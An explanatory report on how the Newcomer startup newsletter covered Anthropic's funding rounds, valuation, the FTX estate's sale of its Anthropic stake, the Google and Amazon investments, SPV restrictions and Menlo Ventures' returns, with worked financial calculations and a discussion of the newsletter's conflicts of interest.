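# The Newcomer newsletter's reporting on Anthropic's funding, valuation and investors

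## What is Newcomer, and how does it report on Anthropic?

Newcomer is an American newsletter about startups and venture capital, which is investment in young private companies with the potential to grow very large. The journalist Eric Newcomer founded it in October 2020 and publishes it on the subscription platform Substack. The business also runs conferences, which bring in most of its money. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, is one of the companies it follows most closely. Anthropic's value rose from about $5 billion in 2023 to well over $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November 2026.

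### Eric Newcomer and his business

Eric Newcomer had expected to cover politics. Owens reports in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business* that the Washington Examiner laid him off from his first full-time job, and that Jessica Lessin, who had just left the Wall Street Journal, hired him in 2013 as the first employee of what became The Information, which charged $400 a year for technology news and had no free articles. Newcomer credits Lessin with showing him that journalism for a narrow, affluent audience could be very lucrative. In 2014 he moved to Bloomberg, where he broke stories about Uber and grew tired of editors who wanted less opinion in his copy.

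When he left, Talking Biz News printed part of his launch statement, in which he said he had quit "to write for the industry", meaning founders, their employees and their funders, along with "the people who think they should be fired." His tagline was "Your Seat at the Cap Table". A cap table lists who owns how much of a company.

The newsletter drew attention in January 2021 with an inside look at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and by February it had 1,000 paying subscribers. Growth then slowed. Axios' *Substack writer Eric Newcomer says his revenue surpassed $1M in 2023* (2024) reported more than 2,000 paying subscribers at $200 a year, up from $150 at launch. In a fifth-anniversary post in autumn 2025, Eric Newcomer reported more than 2,700 paying subscribers and more than 100,000 free ones.

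Revenue grew faster than the paying readership. In his fourth-anniversary post in October 2024, Eric Newcomer reported revenue of $1.6 million and net income of $712,000 for 2023. He expected revenue of more than $2 million for 2024 and, a year later, more than $3 million for 2025, with a profit of about $1 million. At full price, 2,700 subscriptions would bring in $540,000, less than a fifth of the revenue he expected for 2025. Events supply most of the rest. Owens put their share at 75% or more in 2024. All these figures come from Eric Newcomer, including those that Axios and Owens published.

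Eric Newcomer wrote alone until January 2024, when Madeline Renbarger joined from Business Insider. Jonathan Weber, a former editor-in-chief of the Industry Standard and the SF Standard, edits and writes. Tom Dotan came from the Wall Street Journal in 2025 and is now senior correspondent. Sar mentions in *A chat with Eric Newcomer, the indie scoop machine* that Dotan had already co-hosted a podcast with Newcomer. Cain Hillier's byline appears on weekly issues in 2026. Much of the Anthropic coverage therefore carries other people's bylines. Newcomer promised readers "me saying what I actually believe", and he admits he is still working out what that means when colleagues publish under his surname.

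### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, before he and six co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei is its chair and president, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). Part of the motive, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), was that Amodei and others at OpenAI felt its chief executive, Sam Altman, paid too little attention to safety.

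Anthropic presents safety as its mission to investors as well as to the public. Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) reported that in the week before the listing, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, "We're very paranoid" about AI safety. JPMorgan was hosting the event and was one of the lead banks selling the shares.

### The financial terms

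A private company raises money by selling new shares to investors in a *funding round*. Rounds are named by letter in order, starting with Series A, and Anthropic had reached Series H by May 2026. The share price in a round implies a value for the whole company, and the *post-money valuation* is that value including the new cash.

If a company raises $10 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million, the new investors own 10% of it and the earlier owners' share falls from 100% to 90%. This fall is called *dilution*. A founder who held 20% before the round now holds 18%, but the stake is still worth $18 million on paper, because the company was valued at $90 million before the round and $100 million after it. The $100 million figure applies the price investors paid for a tenth of the company to the whole company, and nobody has paid that full amount.

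In a *secondary sale*, one holder sells existing shares to another. The company receives nothing, and only the seller's percentage falls. The price can differ a good deal from the price in the last funding round. Weber and Renbarger noted in September 2025 that a March funding round had valued OpenAI at $300 billion and later secondary sales had valued it at $500 billion.

Some investors invest through a *special purpose vehicle*, or SPV, a fund that pools their money to buy a stake in a single company. An SPV can include people the company may not have chosen as owners, and Anthropic wanted to limit SPVs in its 2025 round.

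*Run-rate revenue* is easy to misread as a year's sales. It takes recent revenue, often one month's, and scales it up to twelve months, so for a fast-growing company it is far higher than the past year's revenue. Weber and Renbarger reported that Anthropic's run-rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and that the company projected $9 billion by the end of the year. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a draft of its prospectus that Reuters obtained. The $9 billion and $4.6 billion figures are compatible because December sales of $750 million would give a run-rate of $9 billion, even if sales were much lower earlier in the year.

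Venture funds measure their success mainly by TVPI and IRR. *TVPI*, total value to paid-in capital, is what a fund has paid out plus the value of what it still holds, divided by the money its investors put in. *IRR*, the internal rate of return, expresses the gain as a yearly rate, so the same gain produces a higher IRR if it comes sooner. A fund that turns $10 million into $30 million has a TVPI of 3 whether it takes two years or ten, but its IRR is about 73% over two years and under 12% over ten. Either measure can consist largely of paper gains, because funds count unsold stakes at their latest valuation.

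Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's *initial public offering* (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Trading on the Nasdaq opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026.

### Scoops, weekly analysis and opinion

Newcomer's posts on Anthropic contain three kinds of claim, and each needs a different check. Some are scoops based on figures from a source. For instance, *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026) reported returns for a venture firm with a large Anthropic stake, using data from "a source familiar with the firm's performance". Readers have to trust that the documents are genuine and that the selection is fair. People who pass on a fund's results may also want those results known, which is a reason to ask what is missing, though not to think the numbers are false.

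The weekly issue, which comes out on Fridays, mostly interprets news that other outlets broke. For example, *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) discussed Anthropic's draft prospectus and credited Reuters with the scoop. The draft showed an operating loss of around $8 billion for 2025 and commitments to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years. The newsletter pointed out that these numbers stop before February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the model that Dotan and colleagues credit with the company's dominance in coding agents and the jump in revenue that followed. They wrote that judging the company without that model would be like judging Marvel before *Iron Man*. This interpretation seems sensible, but it doesn't confirm the figures, which still rest on Reuters' reporting.

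The newsletter often mixes opinion and reporting in the same post. Eric Newcomer wanted it that way, and left Bloomberg partly over the issue. In September 2025 Weber and Renbarger reported the terms of Anthropic's latest round and, a few paragraphs later, placed the AI companies on a political spectrum, with Google at the center, Elon Musk's xAI on the far right and Amodei as "the center-left contender". They also found it hard to see Anthropic as a trillion-dollar seller of business software. Fourteen months later, the stock market valued the company at more than a trillion dollars. That misjudgment is weak evidence about the reliability of the figures in the same issue, which came from elsewhere.

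### What the paywall hides

When Owens asked Eric Newcomer how he decides what to charge for, Newcomer gave no general rule. Often the best reporting is free and the paywall comes near the end. Sometimes it comes after a few sentences, typically on a scoop, because exclusive stories persuade readers to pay. The Anthropic coverage follows both patterns. In the September 2025 issue, the whole essay on the company was free, while shorter items on Google's antitrust case and a slow August for deals were paywalled. The free part of the Menlo post gives the headline result and describes the source, but the fund-by-fund charts and the takeaways are behind the paywall.

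A reader without a subscription can usually see what the newsletter claims and roughly where the claim came from, but may not see the numbers behind a scoop. If the source is also unnamed, the reader can check very little. A caveat that seems to be missing may be in the paid part, so it would be unfair to criticize the post for omitting it. Another outlet that quotes Newcomer's figure has confirmed it only if it did its own reporting, and a company statement or regulatory filing is stronger evidence than any number of such quotations.

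### Summits, sponsors and investors

Owens reports that the conferences began in 2023, when Eric Newcomer was flying to San Francisco for his bachelor party and wanted a business reason for the trip. He borrowed the offices of Volley, a voice-gaming company run by two of his friends. The offices were in Hayes Valley, a neighborhood nicknamed Cerebral Valley for its AI startups. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit now takes place twice a year, and people must apply to attend.

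Newcomer's summits let attendees meet other people in the business. At the first, the head of the data company Databricks met the founder of MosaicML, an AI startup that Databricks later bought for $1.3 billion. In *Anthropic, Scale & Databricks CEOs Will Speak*, Newcomer used this story to promote a later summit. Tickets for November 2026 cost $1,299 at the standard rate, $199 for founders, and $2,999 for people in professional services and business development, according to Renbarger (2026), in *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*.

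Anthropic's leaders have been regular guests. Daniela Amodei spoke in 2023 and Dario Amodei in 2024, according to Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak*. Eric Newcomer conducted the 2024 interview and reissued it as a podcast. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, addressed more than 300 people in November 2025, according to Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*. The organizers billed Dario Amodei again for November 12, 2026, a week before the listing. Anthropic thus supplies some of the speakers who help the newsletter sell tickets and sponsorships, which gives its reporter something to lose by angering the company.

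Anthropic's investors are also close to Newcomer's business. Venture investors subscribe to the newsletter, attend its summits and talk to its reporters, and at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money on Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*. Eric Newcomer acknowledges the overlap in his 2024 post, which refers to "my sources (our customers)" and describes the newsletter as expressly pro-capitalism and pro-tech.

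Newcomer's *We're Back. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit Will Bring Together Leaders*, which announced the November 2025 summit, does not list Anthropic as a sponsor. The listed sponsors included Oracle with Nvidia, the data center company IREN, and the venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Index Ventures. Anthropic was also not among the twelve sponsors that Renbarger listed on October 1, 2026, when some places were still open. Neither list shows which of the sponsoring venture firms own Anthropic shares.

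Eric Newcomer addressed conflicts of interest in the 2025 anniversary post. He hopes to work with so many venture funds that readers can believe he isn't beholden to any one of them. This is a better response to concerns about a single sponsor than to concerns about a whole industry, and he concedes that there will "always be a juggling act between being an insider and being independent." He also disclosed his personal investments, which were in the startups Protege and Concourse and in Substack and Volley, but not in Anthropic.

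There is no public evidence that the summits have changed Newcomer's coverage of Anthropic, some of which is unflattering. In September 2025, between Dario Amodei's summit appearance and Krieger's, Weber and Renbarger called the company's acceptance of Qatari money "a climb-down" for a chief executive who had earlier refused funds from the Middle East. In the same post, they described Claude as a laggard against ChatGPT in the consumer market. These passages are evidence against the idea that access leads to favorable coverage, but they don't show whether it affects which stories the newsletter pursues, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

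## What happened to the FTX stake, and how did Google and Amazon become major investors?

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded, was among Anthropic's largest early investors. It went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 the lawyers and bankers running its estate sold the Anthropic shares to help repay customers. By then Google and Amazon had become Anthropic's main backers. Both have large cloud businesses that rent out computing power, and they paired their investments with agreements for Anthropic to use their clouds.

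Newcomer did little original reporting on the FTX stake or on Google's and Amazon's investments, so most of this account comes from court documents and other outlets. Eric Newcomer followed FTX's collapse closely. *Read Sam Bankman-Fried's Email to the Investors He's Ghosting* printed the message that Bankman-Fried sent on the day he announced a sale of the exchange to its rival Binance. Later that week, in *A Dot-Com Level Unwinding?*, Newcomer (2022) expressed amazement that a company valued at $32 billion could fail. No headline in Newcomer's *Sitemap* for 2023, the year Google and Amazon first invested, names Anthropic. A week after Google's first deal, Newcomer (2023) led *Microsoft Scares Google, Coatue Is Buying Again* with the threat that Microsoft's new Bing search engine posed to Google, and the free part of that issue doesn't mention Google's stake in Anthropic.

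### How FTX came to own the shares

FTX paid $500 million for its stake in 2021 through a subsidiary named Clifton Bay, according to the crypto news site Unchained, which describes the purchase as 8% of Anthropic. That percentage is probably too low for 2021. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) put Anthropic's valuation that year at $3.4 billion, so $500 million would have bought about 13% to 15%, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. The 8% figure matches FTX's holding in January 2024, after later share issues had diluted it to 7.84%.

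When FTX failed, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a charitable movement that Bankman-Fried had funded, worried about who would get its Anthropic shares. In the thread *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, one commenter used a reported $4 billion valuation to estimate that all the investors in that funding round together held about 14%, far too little for control. Another expected that recovering "anything like dollar-for-dollar" would be very hard. That was a reasonable guess at the time, since ChatGPT was brand new or not yet out and few people outside the field had heard of Anthropic.

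### The sale

By June 2023 the prospects for FTX's customers looked much better. Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers* reported that Perella Weinberg, the investment bank handling FTX's assets, was quietly offering investors hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of FTX's Anthropic shares. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic that September raised hopes further, although Perella Weinberg declined to comment for Blockworks' *Is Amazon's investment in Anthropic a win for FTX creditors?*

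In early February 2024, FTX said it planned to sell its Anthropic stake. Its attorney, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that repaying customers and creditors in full was "within reach" but not guaranteed. Axios estimated that the stake could fetch well over $2 billion. It seems to have scaled up the original $500 million by the rise in Anthropic's valuation, ignoring dilution. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Securitiex's *Complex forecast topic*, put Anthropic's 2024 valuation at $18 billion. Scaling $500 million by the rise in valuation from $3.4 billion to $18 billion gives about $2.6 billion, but FTX's 7.84% stake would be worth only $1.4 billion at that valuation. The estate ended up with slightly less than that.

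Later in February, the bankruptcy court cleared the way for a sale. On March 8, Renbarger (2024) reported in Newcomer's *Bitcoin's Surge* that bidders had made their offers, citing The Information. She added that Perella Weinberg had asked for at least $30 a share, which would bring in nearly $1.2 billion. The price was right, but the total was about a tenth too low, because $1.2 billion at $30 a share implies 40 million shares and the estate eventually sold about 44.5 million. Renbarger also noted that FTX customers would get back the value of their crypto on the date of the bankruptcy, and that prices had risen a great deal since.

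Court documents later in March showed that the estate had agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million in the first sale, as The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported. The biggest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, took 16.6 million shares for $500 million. ATIC has ties to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million shares for about $100 million, and Fidelity-managed funds bought nearly 1.5 million for over $44 million.

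By the start of June the estate had sold the remaining 15 million shares, again at $30 each, for just over $452 million. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* and a post on Binance both cite bankruptcy filings for this and name the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer, with 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion. FTX had paid $500 million for the shares, so its profit was about $840 million, not the "total gain of $1.3 billion" quoted in the Binance post.

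These were secondary sales, so Anthropic received none of the money. The price was fair for early 2024, since $1.34 billion for 7.84% of the company implies a total value of about $17 billion, close to that year's $18 billion valuation.

### Why Saudi buyers were excluded

Anthropic had some say over who could buy. CNBC reported on March 22, 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi money and that its executives had cited national security. Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024) reprints the story, which rests on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* adds that Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but were not involved in running the sale. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* also repeats the claim that Anthropic ruled out Saudi money. All three articles rely on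 CNBC, so they count as one piece of evidence.

If CNBC was right, the founders could also have blocked ATIC from buying its stake of about 2.9% in Anthropic, but they didn't. The national security objection therefore applied to Saudi Arabia and not to Gulf governments in general, at least for shares sold by someone other than Anthropic. Nothing public explains why Anthropic treated Abu Dhabi differently. In 2025 Anthropic itself sought new capital from the Gulf, including from Qatar.

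### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026. In a tech forum post titled *FTX's former Anthropic stake would be worth about $75B at today's valuation*, adam_rida multiplied that figure by 7.84% to estimate the value of what FTX had given up. The product is closer to $76 billion, many times the $8 billion to $9 billion that the post gives as the shortfall in customers' accounts.

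The post gives its figure as "before further dilution", and the dilution is large. Anthropic sold new shares in four lettered rounds between the FTX sale and May 2026. Each round shrank the older holdings by the new investors' share, which is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. In Series E, for example, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation, according to Newsio's *Anthropic in talks to raise fresh capital at $170 billion valuation* (2025). New investors got 5.7% of the company, so a 7.84% stake fell to 7.84% × (1 − 0.057), or 7.39%. The figures for the next three rounds come from Weber and Renbarger, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) and the company's announcement, Anthropic (2026).

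| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Bought by new investors | FTX's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | 7.39% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | 6.87% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 6.33% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 5.90% |

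A stake of 5.9% would have been worth about $57 billion, a quarter less than the simple product.

Even $57 billion is probably too high. The calculation leaves out shares that Anthropic issued to employees after January 2024 and investments made outside the lettered rounds. Amazon's $4 billion investment of November 2024 was a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares later, according to the Journal report that Securitiex quotes. If that note had become shares at the Series E valuation, it would have cut the FTX stake to about 5.5%, worth $53 billion. A holder selling such a large block would also have had trouble getting the full price.

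The $30 a share that buyers paid in 2024 can't be compared directly with the $83 share price at the November 2026 listing. FTX's 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of the company, which implies about 570 million shares in total. At $83 each, those would be worth only $47 billion, so Anthropic must have split its shares between the two dates, giving holders many new shares for each old one.

In hindsight, the estate missed a very large gain by selling its shares, but it could hardly have kept them. Its job was to repay people whose money had been stuck since 2022, and keeping the shares would have made them wait while the estate bet on one private startup.

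### Google and Amazon invest

Google invested first, putting in $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic in February 2023, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*. That implies a valuation of about $3 billion, no higher than when FTX invested. Anthropic named Google Cloud its "preferred cloud provider", and Google planned to build large clusters of AI chips on which Anthropic could train its models.

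Amazon followed in September 2023, committing up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Amazon Web Services (AWS) became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", according to the announcement quoted in Fortune (2023). OODA Loop's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence* reports that the word "preferred" had since disappeared from Anthropic's February post about Google.

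Amazon had its own reasons to invest quickly. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) described AWS as "scrambling to stay relevant" after ChatGPT, and the deal gave it a leading model. Amazon paid $1.25 billion at first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. *Amazon scrambles for its place in the AI race* (Heath) called the second payment Amazon's largest ever investment in another company. That same week, the headline of *YC Startups Land Funding Ahead of Demo Day* (Renbarger, 2024) included "Anthropic Raises Billions", but only subscribers could read the item.

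Google agreed in October 2023 to invest another $2 billion. It paid $500 million immediately and was to pay the rest over an unspecified period, according to The Decoder's *Google invests two billion dollars in ChatGPT competitor Anthropic*.

On November 22, 2024, Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, which Fortune covered in *Amazon just threw another $4 billion at startup Anthropic* (2024). This brought Amazon's total to $8 billion. Newcomer interviewed Amodei on stage that same week and published the recording in *Listen to Anthropic's Dario Amodei from Cerebral Valley*. His introduction to the recording doesn't mention Amazon.

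The largest sums came in April 2026. Amazon announced $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and days later Google committed up to $40 billion, as Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported. Google invested $10 billion immediately, and the other $30 billion depends on "performance milestones", according to Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years*. The same article puts Google's earlier investments at $3 billion. If those figures are right, each company has invested about $13 billion.

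The investors got little formal power for sums like these. Legal filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not go above 15%, and had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Amazon also described its stake as a minority one. But the investors have influence as suppliers too, because a company that trains its models on an investor's chips can't easily leave. This dependence worried critics as early as 2023, and some feared it might weaken Anthropic's commitment to safety. Having two such suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, since each knows that Anthropic can take more of its work to the other.

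### How the money comes back

AI companies describe computing deals in gigawatts, the electrical power the data centers draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the announcement Siegler quotes, Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring more than a gigawatt online in 2026. The April 2026 deals were far larger, with up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from an arrangement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also committed to spend $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years, according to Computing.

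Much of what Google and Amazon invest can therefore return to them as payment for computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a startup, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue over the life of the contract and still holds the shares as an asset. If running the servers cost it $6 billion, it has acquired $10 billion worth of shares for $6 billion.

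Computing says of the Google deal, "It all sounds very circular." One objection is that the arrangement makes demand look stronger than it is. Revenue normally shows that a customer wanted the product enough to spend its own money, but here the seller supplied the money. Investors may then treat that revenue as proof that AI is paying off and value both companies more highly, which makes the next deal easier to finance. The arrangement also concentrates risk. If Anthropic failed, Google and Amazon would lose a huge customer and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time, after building data centers for it.

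The criticism fitted Anthropic better in its early years. At the start of 2025, Amazon alone had committed $8 billion, while Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion, so investors' money must have paid for much of its computing. By May 2026, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue above $47 billion. Even if Google invests everything it has offered, its total of $43 billion would cover only about a fifth of the $200 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with it. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

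It is unclear whether Anthropic can afford what it has promised. The Google contract alone averages $40 billion a year, which is most of the May 2026 revenue run-rate, and Anthropic also has to pay Amazon and others. The company's own forecasts have been too low so far. Computing cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected $18 billion in revenue in 2026, and at the May rate it would take in that much in under five months. But it would still have to pay the computing bills if growth stalled.

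## What did Newcomer report as Anthropic's valuation rose?

Anthropic's valuation rose from about $18 billion in early 2024 to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November 2026. Its revenue grew even faster, so investors paid less per dollar of revenue in each successive round.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series D, 2024 | Over $500 million from Menlo Ventures alone | About $18 billion | – | – |
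| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion (January) | About 60 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | About 36 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| IPO at $83 a share, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About $80 billion (October) | 19 |
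| Market close, November 20, 2026 | – | $1.6 trillion | About $80 billion (October) | 20 |

Anthropic (2025) announced the Series F figures, and the company also published the Series H figures and the price and number of shares in the IPO. The 2024 valuation is less exact. Weber and Renbarger described $183 billion as ten times what the company was worth early that year, which fits the Wall Street Journal's figure of $18 billion. The $80 billion run-rate is an estimate from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The last two valuations are "fully diluted", meaning they count both existing shares and those that employees and others have a right to receive.

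### Real demand in a bubble

In August 2025 investors were arguing about whether AI was a bubble. Sam Altman had just told reporters that investors were overexcited, and a paper from MIT's Project NANDA had found that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects brought no financial gain. In *Let it Ride or Abandon Ship?*, Dotan, Renbarger and Weber (2025) agreed that valuations were in some sort of bubble but argued that demand for AI products was real. They blamed the failed pilots on companies integrating AI badly into their work, not on the models.

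Newcomer's main evidence was revenue, which sources said was surging at Anthropic and three other AI startups, Cohere, Perplexity and Runway. The figures are for subscribers only, but the free part of the post suggested that Anthropic's growth was the best sign of "some rationality in the irrational exuberance." Anthropic was then finalizing a funding round at a valuation of $170 billion, nearly three times its valuation in March.

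Eleven days later Anthropic announced the round at $183 billion and said its run-rate revenue was over $5 billion, five times the figure at the start of the year. The accounts in its prospectus later supported this claim of rapid growth, showing 2025 revenue at 12 times that of 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue was growing fast but could still be fragile. Reuters also reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. Some of the spending may also have been wasteful. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly sales at the time, which is alarming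 if true but large enough to make the account doubtful.

The customer base has broadened since. According to Sacra's summary of the prospectus, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The August judgment about demand has held up well. The talk of a bubble has so far been less useful to investors, because shares bought in that round had gained roughly five- or sixfold by the IPO, after dilution.

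### Stacked SPVs

The same post warned about "stacked" SPVs, which buy into another SPV instead of buying a company's shares directly. The second SPV either owns the shares or has bought into a third.

Each layer charges fees. Suppose every SPV takes 5% of the money up front and later takes 20% of its investors' profit. Someone who puts $100 into a single SPV owns $95 of shares. If the shares double, the SPV holds $190, keeps a fifth of the $90 profit and pays out $172. With two layers, the outer SPV passes $95 to the inner one, which buys $90.25 of shares. When those double to $180.50, the inner SPV keeps 20% of the $85.50 profit and pays $163.40 to the outer one. The outer SPV then keeps 20% of the remaining $63.40 profit and pays the investor $150.72.

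The gain on $100 is therefore $100 for a direct owner, $72 through one SPV and about $51 through two. If the share price doesn't move, the investor loses $5 with one layer and nearly $10 with two.

Losing the whole investment is a worse risk than fees. The investor in the outer SPV has a claim on a fund that has a claim on another fund, and may never see proof that the last fund in the chain owns any shares. If it doesn't, or if the company refuses to recognize its purchase, everyone who invested through it has paid for nothing.

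Anthropic had its own reasons to object to SPVs. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO explains that they create legal and record-keeping work for a company, and that finance chiefs want control over which ones they accept. In 2025 Anthropic could be strict because it had more willing investors than it needed. Business Insider, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic told Menlo Ventures, one of its largest backers, to invest its own capital and not to use an SPV as it had in an earlier round. Telecom Live summarized the story in *OpenAI-rival Anthropic sets limits on how investors can participate*. Newcomer treated the restriction as a warning about the wider market.

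Later events seem to support the warning. In a notice dated February 11, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that any sale of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, was void unless its board had approved it. In April, Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor, told Bloomberg that the crackdown signaled a "reckoning" for private markets, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Anthropic sends jolt through market for buying shares in hot pre-IPO startups* (2026).

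The company went further in May, when it named eight firms it accused of offering unauthorized shares, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reported. They included Hiive and Forge Global, two well-known marketplaces for private shares. Quartz (2026) reported that the notice also barred SPVs from holding any Anthropic stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) pointed out that many people, and perhaps some institutions, might believe they owned Anthropic shares when they didn't.

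A complete ban is hard to reconcile with the company's history. Menlo had used an SPV in 2024, and OnlyCFO notes that several SPVs apparently bought shares in the FTX bankruptcy sale. Most likely, the ban applies to transfers the board never approved, and older SPVs that had board approval kept their shares.

### A trillion-dollar software seller

Weber and Renbarger wrote on September 5, 2025, after the round had closed. Anthropic had sought $5 billion and raised $13 billion. They reported a projection that its run-rate revenue would grow ninefold over the year to $9 billion. Run-rate revenue had only just passed $5 billion in August, so it still had to grow nearly 80% in four months. Sacra puts the year-end figure at $9 billion, which matches the projection.

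They also compared Anthropic with OpenAI, whose run-rate was $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and, by outside estimates, $15 billion to $20 billion by the end of 2025. They described OpenAI's growth as about half of Anthropic's. By their own numbers, it was at most a third, since OpenAI's run-rate grew by up to 264% and Anthropic's by 800%.

They also put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 85%, and individuals' share of OpenAI's at 70%. PitchBook (2026), a June report from the investment data company, put Anthropic's business share at 80%. The prospectus doesn't give this share. It divides revenue into usage charges, which were 79% in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, which were 21%, but companies buy subscriptions for their staff and individual programmers pay for usage. The prospectus's figure for large customers is more useful. Customers spending at least $100,000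 a year supplied 74% of revenue. Nearly all of those must be businesses, and many smaller customers are too, so a share of 80% or 85% is plausible.

The post's worst judgment followed from this mix. Weber and Renbarger noted that Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had all started with consumers, and found it "hard to see Anthropic as a trillion-dollar SaaS vendor." SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent online, usually for a fixed monthly price per user. The two writers concluded that Anthropic's next big test was to win over consumers.

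Anthropic reached a valuation of more than a trillion dollars without doing that. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, while Anthropic still earned most of its money from businesses. By February, Wall Street investors had come to favor Anthropic and Google because they sold to companies, Axios reported. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Axios, which cited data from Ramp, a corporate spending company.

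The mistake was probably the comparison with SaaS. A seller that charges per user can't earn more than its price times its customers' headcount. At $20 a month, the price of a standard Claude seat for teams, Anthropic would need more than 330 million seats to reach $80 billion a year. But it charges mainly for the amount of work its models do, and a programming agent can call a model many times during a single task, so spending can rise even if the number of users doesn't. The 11,900 largest customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each in the year to September 2026. Few people foresaw this in September 2025, though the post called AI coding "red-hot" and noted that Anthropic dominated it.

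### Menlo's returns

On July 16, 2026, Renbarger published leaked performance data on Menlo Ventures, a 50-year-old venture firm. The main figure was an internal rate of return of more than 40% on recent funds, whereas its 2015 and 2018 funds had produced middling returns. Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and led its Series D in 2024. It invested about $1 billion in total, ten times as much as it had in any other company, and Renbarger valued the stake at $14 billion.

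Quick gains raise IRR. Money that doubles in one year earns 100% a year, but only about 15% a year if doubling takes five. Anthropic's share price rose by about 91% between Series F and Series G, after allowing for the new shares. Those rounds were just over five months apart, so the gain was equivalent to more than 300% a year. A young fund holding even a modest amount of such stock will report a very high IRR, and Renbarger explained that quick mark-ups at Anthropic and a few other startups had raised the IRRs of Menlo's 2023 and 2026 funds in this way. An IRR of 40% kept up for three years gives a TVPI of about 2.7, which is very good but far below the 14-fold gain on Anthropic alone, because the funds also hold many other companies.

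The leaked data end in March 2026, before Series H raised Anthropic's valuation to $965 billion, so the IRRs were already too low when Renbarger published them. The data also leave out the $100 million Anthology Fund, which Menlo and Anthropic created to back young AI startups, and the SPV that Menlo raised in 2024 to invest only in Anthropic. The SPV is the larger omission because Menlo put more than $500 million into Series D through the SPV and its main fund together, so a large part of its best investment may be missing from the fund figures. The SPV's investors may also differ from those in the main funds.

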